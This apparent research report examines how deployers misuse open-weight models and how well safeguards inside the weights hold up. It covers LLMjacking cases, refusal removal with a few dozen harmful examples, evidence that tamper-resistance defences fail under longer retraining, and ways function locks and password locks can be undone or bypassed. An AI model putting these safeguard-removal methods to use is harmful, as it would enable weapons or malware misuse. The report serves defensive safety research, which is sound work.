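*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar case. On 12 June 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig saw someone use an exposed model server to run a program that looked for weaknesses in computer systems and planned how to exploit them. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could follow its design and see its developer improve it over several hours. It requested seven models by name, including an altered copy of Llama 3.3 70B. All its targets were on private practice networks. Clark accepts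 that the tool might have had a legitimate purpose, but taking someone else's computing power without permission was still theft.

By October there was evidence of use against real victims. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports Symantec research on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

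The owners in these cases were careless, and unlike malicious deployers, they have good reason to accept safeguards. A password and a firewall would keep out most of the strangers, but few owners seem to have them. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services in a September survey had a login barrier. A password would not stop an owner from using the server to write malware.

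The number of exposed servers is increasing, although the totals include different kinds of software. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. More than 40% of them ran n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and may not have held a model. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

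### Who gets noticed

Criminals also leave their own servers open. In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to members of two ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the servers held stolen passwords, 46 versions of file-locking software and 8,257 messages exchanged with AI systems. In November, CloudSEK examined the exposed server of a member of a third group, Rhysida. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* describes notes that the criminal's coding agent kept so each new session could continue the work of the last.

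These records are strong evidence that working criminals use AI, but neither report establishes which models the criminals used, so the records are weak evidence about open-weight models. The Rhysida member's coding agent, OpenCode, is open source, but it can send requests to a hosted model as easily as to a private one.

Researchers found both sets of records only because the criminals were careless. Suppose one misuser in five is careless, and a careless misuser is 20 times as likely as a careful one to be found. Careless people would then make up five-sixths of the cases that researchers see:

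(0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 4 / 4.8 ≈ 83%

The figures are invented, but any large difference in detection rates has the same effect. A profile of the typical misuser based on exposed servers would mostly describe people who forget to secure their servers, and would underestimate the skill of other misusers.

A deployer who keeps a model on a disconnected machine won't appear in an internet scan or a decoy's logs. Casper and colleagues accept that researchers struggle to track how people use open-weight models. A low number of documented cases is therefore consistent with either very little private misuse or a great deal. Police who seize a computer may find the model, prompts and results together, but only after something else has led them to the suspect.

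## Which safeguards survive in the deployer's hands

A deployer who runs a model on a disconnected machine can delete every filter, and nobody can revoke their access. Any technical protection that remains has to be inside the weights, which the deployer can also change. Its effectiveness depends on how difficult and expensive it is to remove.

### Durability as a cost

A safeguard's durability is the lowest cost at which someone can undo it. The cost has four parts:

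- data, meaning examples of the knowledge or behaviour that the safeguard holds back;
- computation, meaning processor time for further training;
- skill, meaning the ability to set up the training and notice when it goes wrong;
- lost quality, meaning how much worse the altered model becomes at everything else.

Lost quality counts because someone with a dangerous project needs a model that is competent as well as willing. If an alteration *a* produces the model *M*ₐ, durability is

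*D* = min { cost(*a*) : *H*(*M*ₐ) > *h* and *Q*(*M*ₐ) > *q* }

Here *H* measures harmful ability and *Q* measures general quality, and the thresholds *h* and *q* are the levels of each that the misuser needs. The minimum is taken over every possible alteration, and nobody can test them all. A successful attack shows that durability is no higher than the resources the attack used, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different one would succeed with the same resources or fewer.

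Suppose a safeguard resists 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, but fails after 400. A developer that stopped testing at 100 would report success, although the other 300 steps might cost a deployer a few dollars. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer must choose a defence before release and the deployer then decides how long to train, so the developer can't win by training for longer.

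### Refusing and being unable

Refusal training leaves a model able to give the answers it refuses to give, like a chemist who won't explain how to make a poison but could after a change of mind. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the ability itself, so that the model is like someone who never studied chemistry, but it often just makes the model do badly on tests without removing the ability.

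*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research suggesting that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability intact, so a little more training can bring it back. Quizzing a model at release can't show whether an ability is suppressed or missing. A better test is to train the model briefly on the subject and compare its progress with that of a model that never learned it. If the first model improves much faster, it probably still had the ability.

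Developers seldom test whether safeguards survive hostile retraining before they release a model. Casper and colleagues found published results of such tests for only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, testing only the original version can make safeguards look much stronger than they are. Ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

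### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much more dangerous models are without their refusals. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing the refusals.

They measured knowledge as the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals would not lower the score. They measured compliance as the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests in the same three fields that the model answered. Multiplying the two gives "effective dangerous capability", and the safety gap is the change in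 this product when the safeguards are removed.

The table gives the biology results for Llama models after further training on 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Knowledge before and after | Compliance before and after | Product before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
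| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals left the models' knowledge almost unchanged. The gap between the original and altered models on dangerous requests generally widened with size because larger models contain more knowledge. It narrowed at 70 billion parameters only because the original model of that size already answered 18% of those requests.

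The gap can widen without the altered model becoming more dangerous. Among the Qwen models, the product after removal was about the same at 7 billion parameters (0.74) as at 72 billion (0.77), but the gap widened from 0.41 to 0.60 because the larger original model refused more often. Assessments of misuse by deployers should therefore start with the figure after removal.

The loss of quality from removing refusals gave little protection against misuse. Training on the 51 examples cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, but the largest model's score fell only from 97% to 92%. A second removal method, which needed no training, barely reduced quality. Training on 1,000 examples with only safe answers also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 86%. A hospital that adapts a model to its own work could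 therefore remove the refusals by accident, and should test for them again afterwards.

The product is a rough measure. A model guessing at random among four options would score 25% for knowledge, so its product would be 0.25 if it answered every request. Dombrowski and colleagues add that models may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes, in which case the measure overstates the danger. They tested only ordinary refusal training, which was not designed to withstand tampering.

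### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to make models resist tampering. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* judged that a few dozen training examples could undo the existing methods within minutes. Casper and colleagues similarly report that inventors of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that even the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper calls progress very limited but expects better methods soon.

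Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation based on a survey of fifteen defences. Some, which the paper calls "anchoring" defences, try to stop harmful training from making progress. Others, called "self-destruction" defences, let the training work but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process. Both kinds prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated retraining, so a longer attack takes the model beyond those conditions.

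The researchers tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the fastest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

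One defence, VAA, did withstand attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. But the defended Zephyr scored 42.5% on general tests before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, so ordinary users would have had a much less capable model. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.36, but general ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would give, so the model would have been of little use to a misuser.

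Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples. They also limited the attack to three passes through the data, so they can't say whether VAA would have held on Zephyr through more passes. Their results show that surviving a short attack is poor evidence that a safeguard will survive a longer one.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove hazardous texts before training, so that the model never learns what is in them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on the same amount of text. Their filter worked in two stages:

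1. A program searched each document for terms from a list linked to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first had flagged. This removed some harmless biology texts but made hazardous ones less likely to get through. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

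The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology, scoring no better than chance on one form of the test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing biology with up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences applied after training, including the circuit breakers that Yunis and colleagues used to restrict models to a particular purpose.

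A second test gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked hazardous knowledge, rather than just suppressing it. The researchers trained the models on encyclopedia text with no special connection to biology. This soon restored the hazardous knowledge in the models with circuit breakers but not in the filtered models, presumably because the filtered models had never learned it.

Computation is still a small obstacle. The main attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the bottleneck. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the hazardous-knowledge questions and accompanying texts that O'Brien's team used. The team suggests that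 collecting suitable material could cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, but nobody has measured how good the material would have to be.

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information in the prompt. In one test, researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models to answer them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers blocked many of these answers, but no model resisted further training combined with the abstract.

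This weakness may matter little when the deployer can find the right paper, because they can also read it without the model's help. A model that could find, compare and apply fifty papers would add more. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models that know a field may likewise search it better than models that don't, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

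O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the model harder to correct. This had no clear benefit and often improved the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the vocabulary.

The evidence for filtering comes from testing small models, not trained as chat assistants, on factual questions rather than laboratory work. It may not carry over to other kinds of model. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute assessed filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of prose, and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A model may be able to infer some of the removed information from the harmless data that remains, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for language models too.

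### Knowledge, attitudes and code

According to Casper and colleagues, current research suggests that filtering training data can durably keep a model from learning whole fields of science or engineering, but not narrow scientific topics or attitudes such as rudeness and willingness to help with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because specialist facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct them, whereas it can pick up an attitude from almost any kind of writing. In two other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained with it, possibly because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to recognise it.

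Skills with both good and bad uses are even harder to filter out. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computer systems without also removing the ability to defend them, since attack and defense rely on much of the same knowledge.

Programming is a whole field, so a developer might be able to filter all code out of a medical model's training data, but the filter would also discard much else. Code appears in manuals, scientific papers, mathematics lessons and ordinary web pages as well as in specialist documents. The hospital's model, trained on what remained, might struggle with database queries and results in labelled fields.

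Data would also no longer be a bottleneck. Restoring knowledge of dangerous viruses takes scarce material and expert judgement, whereas public code is free and plentiful. The hospital could train the model on ordinary programs and check its progress by running the code it wrote. This might take a lot of computation if the model started from nothing, and none of the experiments above measured how much.

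Filtering out only malware would leave ordinary programming and most of the techniques malware uses. It could remove detailed accounts of particular attacks, which are closer to specialist knowledge, but the administrator with a grudge could paste one into the prompt, just as the researchers pasted in the biology abstracts. So although filtering is a promising safeguard for virology, it is a poor way to exclude code from a deployment.

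### Sealing a model against new learning

Filtering requires training a new model from the start. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a finished model bad at learning a chosen subject after release. This unlearning is "preemptive", whereas ordinary "retrospective" unlearning suppresses what a model already knows.

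They define both sides of the contest. The attacker has the weights and new data on the forbidden subject, and can choose how to train. An attack succeeds if the altered model scores above a set threshold on the forbidden subject and is still useful for normal tasks. The defence succeeds if two conditions hold:

1. No attack in a specified class succeeds.
2. At release, the model's normal performance is at most a small, fixed amount below the original's.

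To show why a new method was needed, the researchers took a model that knew nothing about 20 invented authors and applied earlier unlearning methods to it, using a few facts about each author. They then trained it on different facts about the same authors. They measured extraction strength, which is how much of an answer the model can complete correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.112 at release to 0.326 after training when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it was RMU. The model had never known these facts, so it was learning them rather than recovering them. A low score at release was therefore a poor guide to how easily the model could learn the subject later.

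Gradient sealing relies on how training works. At each step, the training program estimates how much a small change to each weight would reduce the model's errors, and adjusts the weight accordingly. This estimate is the gradient. Many of the weights act through "gates", small functions that control how much of a signal passes to the next part of the network. For a gate with input *u*, the gradient is proportional to

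*c* × φ′(*u*) × *h*

where *h* is the signal entering the layer, *c* covers the effects of the rest of the network, and φ′(*u*) is the slope of the gate's curve. When *u* is far below zero, the curve is almost flat and the slope is close to zero. Changing the weights behind that gate then makes almost no difference to the output, so training hardly adjusts them.

The developer first trains a copy of the model on sample material from the forbidden subject and records which gates become more active. It then selects the gates whose activity rose most and discards the copy. Finally, it trains the original model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero, suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal performance.

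The table compares gradient sealing with the best of eight earlier defences in each test. Scores are percentages measured after an attack, and lower is better. For the invented authors, the score is the highest the model reached while keeping at least 90% of its normal usefulness. For the hazardous subjects, which Zephyr knew before the defence, the score is the share of correct answers after 125 training steps. The attacker's data did not overlap with the developer's.

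| Model and subject | No defence | Best earlier defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, invented authors | 50.1 | 30.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, invented authors | 53.7 | 44.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, invented authors | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, hazardous biology | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, hazardous computer security | 43.8 | 31.1 | 30.2 |

Gradient sealing helped the smallest Llama model but gave almost no protection to Qwen3.5 9B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacked model scored higher with sealing than without it, possibly because the undefended model lost its usefulness earlier in the attack, so its later scores didn't count. On the hazardous subjects, sealing kept scores much closer to the 25% expected from guessing, but it beat the best older method by less than one percentage point.

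The definition of success covers a whole class of attacks, but the experiments mostly used one standard kind of training. The attacks on hazardous subjects lasted only 150 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the filtering study, so Zloczower and colleagues' warning about short attacks applies here too. Sealed models could still learn harmless material, and three of them performed almost the same as unsealed versions after training on economics text. This matters to honest deployers, who often want to adapt a model to their own work.

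### Who a higher cost stops

Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. A deployer with unlimited resources could even ignore the released weights and train a new model. No safeguard can therefore last against every deployer, but few deployers have close to unlimited resources. Zhang's lone graduate, with under $1,000, can't spend $50,000 on training data. The UK AI Security Institute, like Tse and colleagues, sees some value even in filters that anyone can switch off.

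The cost of undoing a safeguard is a weak deterrent because only one person or group has to pay it. If a group spends $50,000 restoring an ability and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages $50 per download, and the downloaders pay nothing if the group gives the model away. People already share models with refusals removed, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of them.

Whether someone publishes an altered model depends on who else wants it. Many people want fewer refusals for harmless reasons, and removing refusals costs little, so many people are willing to publish models altered this way. Far fewer have a reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars teaching a model about dangerous viruses and then give it away. A university laboratory might do so for vaccine research, without thinking about who else would download the model. Altered models that restore missing knowledge should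 still take longer to appear than ones that refuse less. Models that restore missing programming ability would probably appear quickly, since almost every deployer has a harmless use for it.

The kind of obstacle a safeguard creates also matters. Making its removal take 10,000 training steps instead of 100 does little to deter someone who already has the equipment and knows how to use it. Requiring data that only specialists can produce would stop many criminals and most lone individuals, but not a state laboratory that employs the specialists.

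## Locking functions inside weights the deployer holds

Filtering the training data is a poor way to exclude programming. Under SECNEURON, the developer instead leaves the ability in the model, encrypts the parts of the network that support it, and gives each deployer keys to the functions it may use. A hospital with keys for diagnosis and a software firm with keys for programming can download the same file.

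Simpler systems lock a whole model. *CryptoTensors* (2025) encrypts the entire weight file so that a stolen copy won't load. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) alters a small set of sensitive weights, which makes the model useless until a key restores them. Both protect a developer against unlicensed copying, but a customer with the key gets every function.

### How SECNEURON works

SECNEURON locks neurons, the small units that make up some of a network's layers. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Its "activation" is how strongly it responds to a piece of text. The process has six steps:

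1. *Score.* The developer runs sample text for each task through the model and records each neuron's average activation. The neuron's score for a task is that average minus a penalty for its activity on other tasks.
2. *Select.* For each task, the developer takes the highest-scoring neurons until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total.
3. *Group.* Some neurons are important to several tasks. Those that only code selected form one group, those that both code and health selected form another, and so on. Neurons that no task selected form a common group.
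4. *Encrypt.* The developer encrypts each group under its own key with AES, a standard cipher.
5. *Set conditions.* A second kind of encryption ties each key to the attributes of the deployers who may have it, such as being a hospital with a valid licence. Permission for any one task is enough to unlock a group that the task shares with others.
6. *Unlock and remove.* The deployer receives a secret key that matches its attributes, decrypts the groups it is entitled to, and deletes the neurons that remain locked. Encrypted weights are effectively random numbers, so leaving them in would ruin the model's output.

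The formula for the score in step 1 is

*S*(*t*, *n*) = *I*(*t*, *n*) − λ × max *I*(*t*′, *n*)

Here *I*(*t*, *n*) is the average activation of neuron *n* on task *t*, and the maximum is its highest average on any other task, *t*′. The developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty. A high score means the neuron is active on task *t* and quiet on all the others.

Wang and colleagues encrypted a model with 6.7 billion parameters in 137 seconds. They could then change a deployer's permissions by sending a 694-byte key instead of a new 6.4-gigabyte file.

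### An example with three neurons

Suppose a model has three neurons and two tasks, health and code, and the developer sets λ to 0.5.

| Neuron | Activation on health | Activation on code | Health score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Neuron C's code score, for instance, is 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. Selecting the two best neurons for each task gives A and C for health, and B and C for code. The neurons therefore fall into three groups: A for health alone, B for code alone, and C for both.

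A hospital with permission to use the model's health functions can decrypt neurons A and C. Neuron B stays locked, so the hospital's software deletes it. Locking C as well would damage diagnosis, but leaving it in gives the hospital a neuron that is also useful for writing code. Because functions share neurons in this way, a locked function rarely disappears altogether.

The lock depends on each task having enough neurons of its own. For each task, Wang and colleagues found a suitable set containing about 15% of the neurons. At that rate, no more than six tasks would fit in one model, and overlap between tasks could lower the limit.

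### What happened to code

Wang and colleagues tested SECNEURON on language models with 6.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. Locking the coding task cut accuracy on a collection of malicious programs from 59% to 15%. In tests with two tasks per model, accuracy on the permitted task stayed within about 2% of the original.

The results were less clear-cut with five tasks in one model. The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-27b. Asterisks mark locked tasks.

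| Tasks locked | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Health, code | 27.76%* | 59.95% | 50.75%* | 84.95% | 59.41% |
| Health, email, code | 21.64%* | 29.44%* | 36.73%* | 82.69% | 55.95% |

The paper's summary gives 25% as the maximum score on locked tasks, but four of the five locked-task scores in the table are higher. Scores on permitted tasks also fell by more than 2%. With three tasks locked, maths fell by 3.7 percentage points and stories by 4.1.

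Code scored 50.75% when email was permitted and 36.73% when email was locked, probably because permitting email also unlocks the groups of neurons it shares with code. A deployer with more permissions therefore keeps more of the functions it isn't permitted to use.

These figures measure token accuracy, not the share of programs that work. The model predicts each token from the correct text before it. Many tokens in a program are brackets, spaces and repeated names, which a model can often predict without being able to program.

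When a model writes a program, each token it predicts depends on the ones it has already written, including any mistakes. If each prediction were independently right 82% of the time, a ten-token line would match the original about 14% of the time. At 50.75%, it would match about 0.1% of the time. The lock may therefore do more damage than the fall in accuracy suggests. But a program can work without matching the original, so measuring the damage would require running the programs.

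In one example, Wang and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt that someone might use to create ransomware. The original model wrote suitable code, but the locked one produced nothing meaningful. One example can't show how often a locked model would still write easier code, such as the hospital clerk's spreadsheet script.

### What the encryption proves

Wang and colleagues prove that SECNEURON's encryption is as secure as the two ciphers it uses. If neither cipher is broken, a deployer without the right key can't read the locked neurons. Deployers also can't combine their keys to derive a key that none of them was given.

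The paper is inconsistent about the length of its keys. Its algorithms generate a "64-bit AES key", while its results section gives an attacker 2^128 combinations to search. Standard AES keys have at least 128 bits, so the smaller figure may be a mistake. A machine testing a trillion keys a second could try all 2^64 in about seven months but would need about 10^19 years for 2^128.

Even with perfect encryption, the proof covers only the numbers in the locked neurons, not the function they supported. The remaining neurons may still perform part of that function, as the Gemma scores show. The proof against collusion depends on each task having enough neurons of its own, and it does not cover deployers who pool functions they are each permitted to use. A group whose combined permissions cover every task could rebuild the whole model.

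Permissions are also hard to withdraw, because a hostile deployer could save a copy of the decrypted model first. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the keys and the decrypted model in a trusted execution environment, but the scheme would then share that technology's limits.

### Relearning a locked function

Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training restores a locked function. They write that recovering one would require the 2^128 search, but that search is needed only to recover the original neurons. A deployer could leave those encrypted and train the remaining neurons to perform the same function.

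Earlier research gives reason to expect some recovery. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed the neurons that small language models relied on most to recognise names of people, places and organisations. After two passes through the training data, one model's score was within 0.022 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. After eight passes, it matched or exceeded the original. The concepts had moved to other neurons, many of them in earlier layers. Recognising names is much simpler than programming, so the result doesn't predict how long a large model would take to relearn code.

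Password locks have been studied more. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They built the locks to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities, not to protect a product.

Undoing the locks took very little training. On tasks with long answers, including code and maths, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had a different password. In a separate experiment with tiny models, locks built in from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later, but training could still undo them.

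SECNEURON should be harder to undo than a password lock, because it removes neurons that a password lock leaves in place, but nobody has measured how much harder. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) aims to make retraining released weights for any new task require a lot of computation. It assumes the attacker has far less computing power than it would take to train the model or build a comparable unlocked one. Such a lock would also obstruct a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records.

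A deployer may not need to retrain a model to recover a locked function. Google has already published the ordinary weights of Gemma 2, so a hospital with a locked copy can download an unlocked one. SECNEURON can restrict a function only while no comparable model with that function is freely available.

### Tiered Language Models

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, hide some of a model's abilities in the arrangement of its weights. The Tiered Language Model that anyone can download and run lacks these abilities. A secret key lists pairs of components to swap between layers, and making the swaps, which involve about 5% of the parameters, unlocks the hidden abilities.

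Developers can't add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues rearranged 5% of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A tiered model has to learn to work in both arrangements, which takes two stages of training:

1. *Joint training.* Both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable 5% of the parameters learns only from the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learns from both. The public arrangement therefore comes to depend mostly on the parts that don't move.
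2. *Private training.* The developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable part on private data, using the keyed arrangement.

The second stage minimises

*L* = *L*(private) + β × *R*

where *L*(private) is the keyed model's error on the private data, and *R* measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises that drift.

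The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters and gave them three kinds of private ability.

| Private ability | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Spanish text | 650 million | Improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Won over 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
| Recalling 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled all | Recalled none |

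Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step adds only about 5% to the computation, and the smaller tiered model needed only about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text. The researchers also built a model with three keys, which unlocked German, then Turkish, then Spanish.

### Attacks with the full weights

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on the model that had memorised the invented biographies. In each, the attacker has all the weights but not the full key.

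In one test, the attacker trained the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tried to recover the other half. The model learned the training half but recalled nothing from the rest, even after 100 passes through the data. It did no better than models that had not been trained on any of the biographies.

Another test gave the attacker part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. The researchers also looked for traces in the sizes of the weights. A simple detector partly identified the movable components, scoring about 54% on a measure that penalizes both missed components and false alarms, but it couldn't tell which components to swap with each other.

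These results are encouraging for secret facts, but they are much weaker evidence about skills. Nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's, whereas someone who has seen half of a programming course can often solve problems from the other half. The comparison with password locks is uneven for the same reason. El Feghali and colleagues point out that a little private data is enough to open a password lock, but Greenblatt and colleagues were mostly recovering skills rather than secret facts.

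A deployer could try to teach the public arrangement a locked skill from scratch. The instructions that El Feghali and colleagues used for private training are freely available, and the public model learned its half of the biographies as quickly as an ordinary model did. Nothing in these tests suggests that the public model would be hard to train to follow instructions or write code.

The joint training stage also makes code hard to lock. Both arrangements learn everything in the public text, so a developer who wants to lock programming has to keep programs out of that text. Without the key, the hospital's model would then be much like one trained on filtered data, with the same weakness with code.

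The key is another weak point. For the 650-million-parameter model it takes up less than 13 kilobytes, so an authorised user could easily pass it on. Anyone who received it could unlock every copy of the model, and the developer couldn't change the lock on copies already downloaded. El Feghali and colleagues accept that real use would require careful key management. They offer no cryptographic proof and did not test attackers who search systematically for the right arrangement.

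### Removing the function before release

A developer who never wants the hospital to have a function can avoid keys. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a model with a small removable module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, passes through both the main network and the virology module. Training on this text always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the main network, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights.

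Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. Deletion also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method did. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their main test of filtering. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover more.

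Modules may work better than filtering for code, because nobody can label all the code on the web. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from their training data and compared how much a modular model and a filtered model still knew about the subjects they were meant to lack. The modular model's knowledge matched what 60% of ordinary training would produce, compared with 85% for the filtered model, apparently because unlabelled text on a subject still tends to train that subject's module.

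In the Lisp experiment, the main network still learned other programming languages, so the experiment did not test removing programming as a whole. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one when the two overlap, as writing malware and writing database queries do.

### Locks for weights the operator keeps

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes keeping the weights private as the only widely deployed way for a developer to steer a model while preventing others from doing so. Some function locks assume the weights are private, so their good results don't carry over to a model on a deployer's own server.

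He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) designed *LOCKET*, a lock for companies that want to sell chatbot features separately. For each feature, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. The service attaches adapters for the features a customer hasn't bought. Attaching several at once initially made the model refuse everything, so LOCKET limits their combined strength in each layer.

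In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adapters blocked every request in maths, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. Performance on permitted features fell by at most 7%. Adversarial prompts succeeded no more than 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against a password lock. This is good evidence that a hosted service can withhold database queries without spoiling its other features.

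However, the model still has the locked abilities. He and colleagues assume that customers can only send text. They note that people with the weights have reactivated locked features through further training. The adapters are also separate from the main model, so a deployer who controls the machine can run the model without them.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, give each user a profile that reduces the network's capacity at chosen points. One model had 84 of these points with ten levels each, which allows 10^84 settings. They search for a setting that suppresses a hazardous subject and preserves other subjects. The researchers state that the method doesn't withstand changes to the weights, so they give users access only to outputs.

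Even under that assumption, the results were mixed. Vanagas and colleagues used half of their test questions to choose the settings and saved the other half for a final check, where suppression of hazardous biology and chemistry was at most half as strong as it had first appeared. They found no acceptable setting for computer security on the main model. The best candidate slightly exceeded their limit on damage to ordinary text and didn't suppress the subject in the final check.

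Restrictions that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose a model scores the right answer 1.0 above the next best, and two restrictions each reduce that margin by 0.6. Either one alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together reduce it to −0.2, and the model gets the answer wrong. Something similar may have happened with SECNEURON, under which Gemma lost 1.4 points in maths with two tasks locked and 3.7 with three.

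The table compares the six designs.

| Method | Access assumed | What it locks | Size tested | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECNEURON | Deployer has the partly encrypted weights | Neurons that support a task | 6.7–30 billion | Locked code kept up to 50.75% token accuracy; no retraining test |
| Tiered Language Models | Anyone has the full weights | Abilities in a secret arrangement | 180 and 650 million | A leaked key opens every copy; no test of relearning skills |
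| Modular pretraining | Deployer has weights without the module | Knowledge of a subject | 50 million–5 billion | Overlapping abilities; only small retraining attacks |
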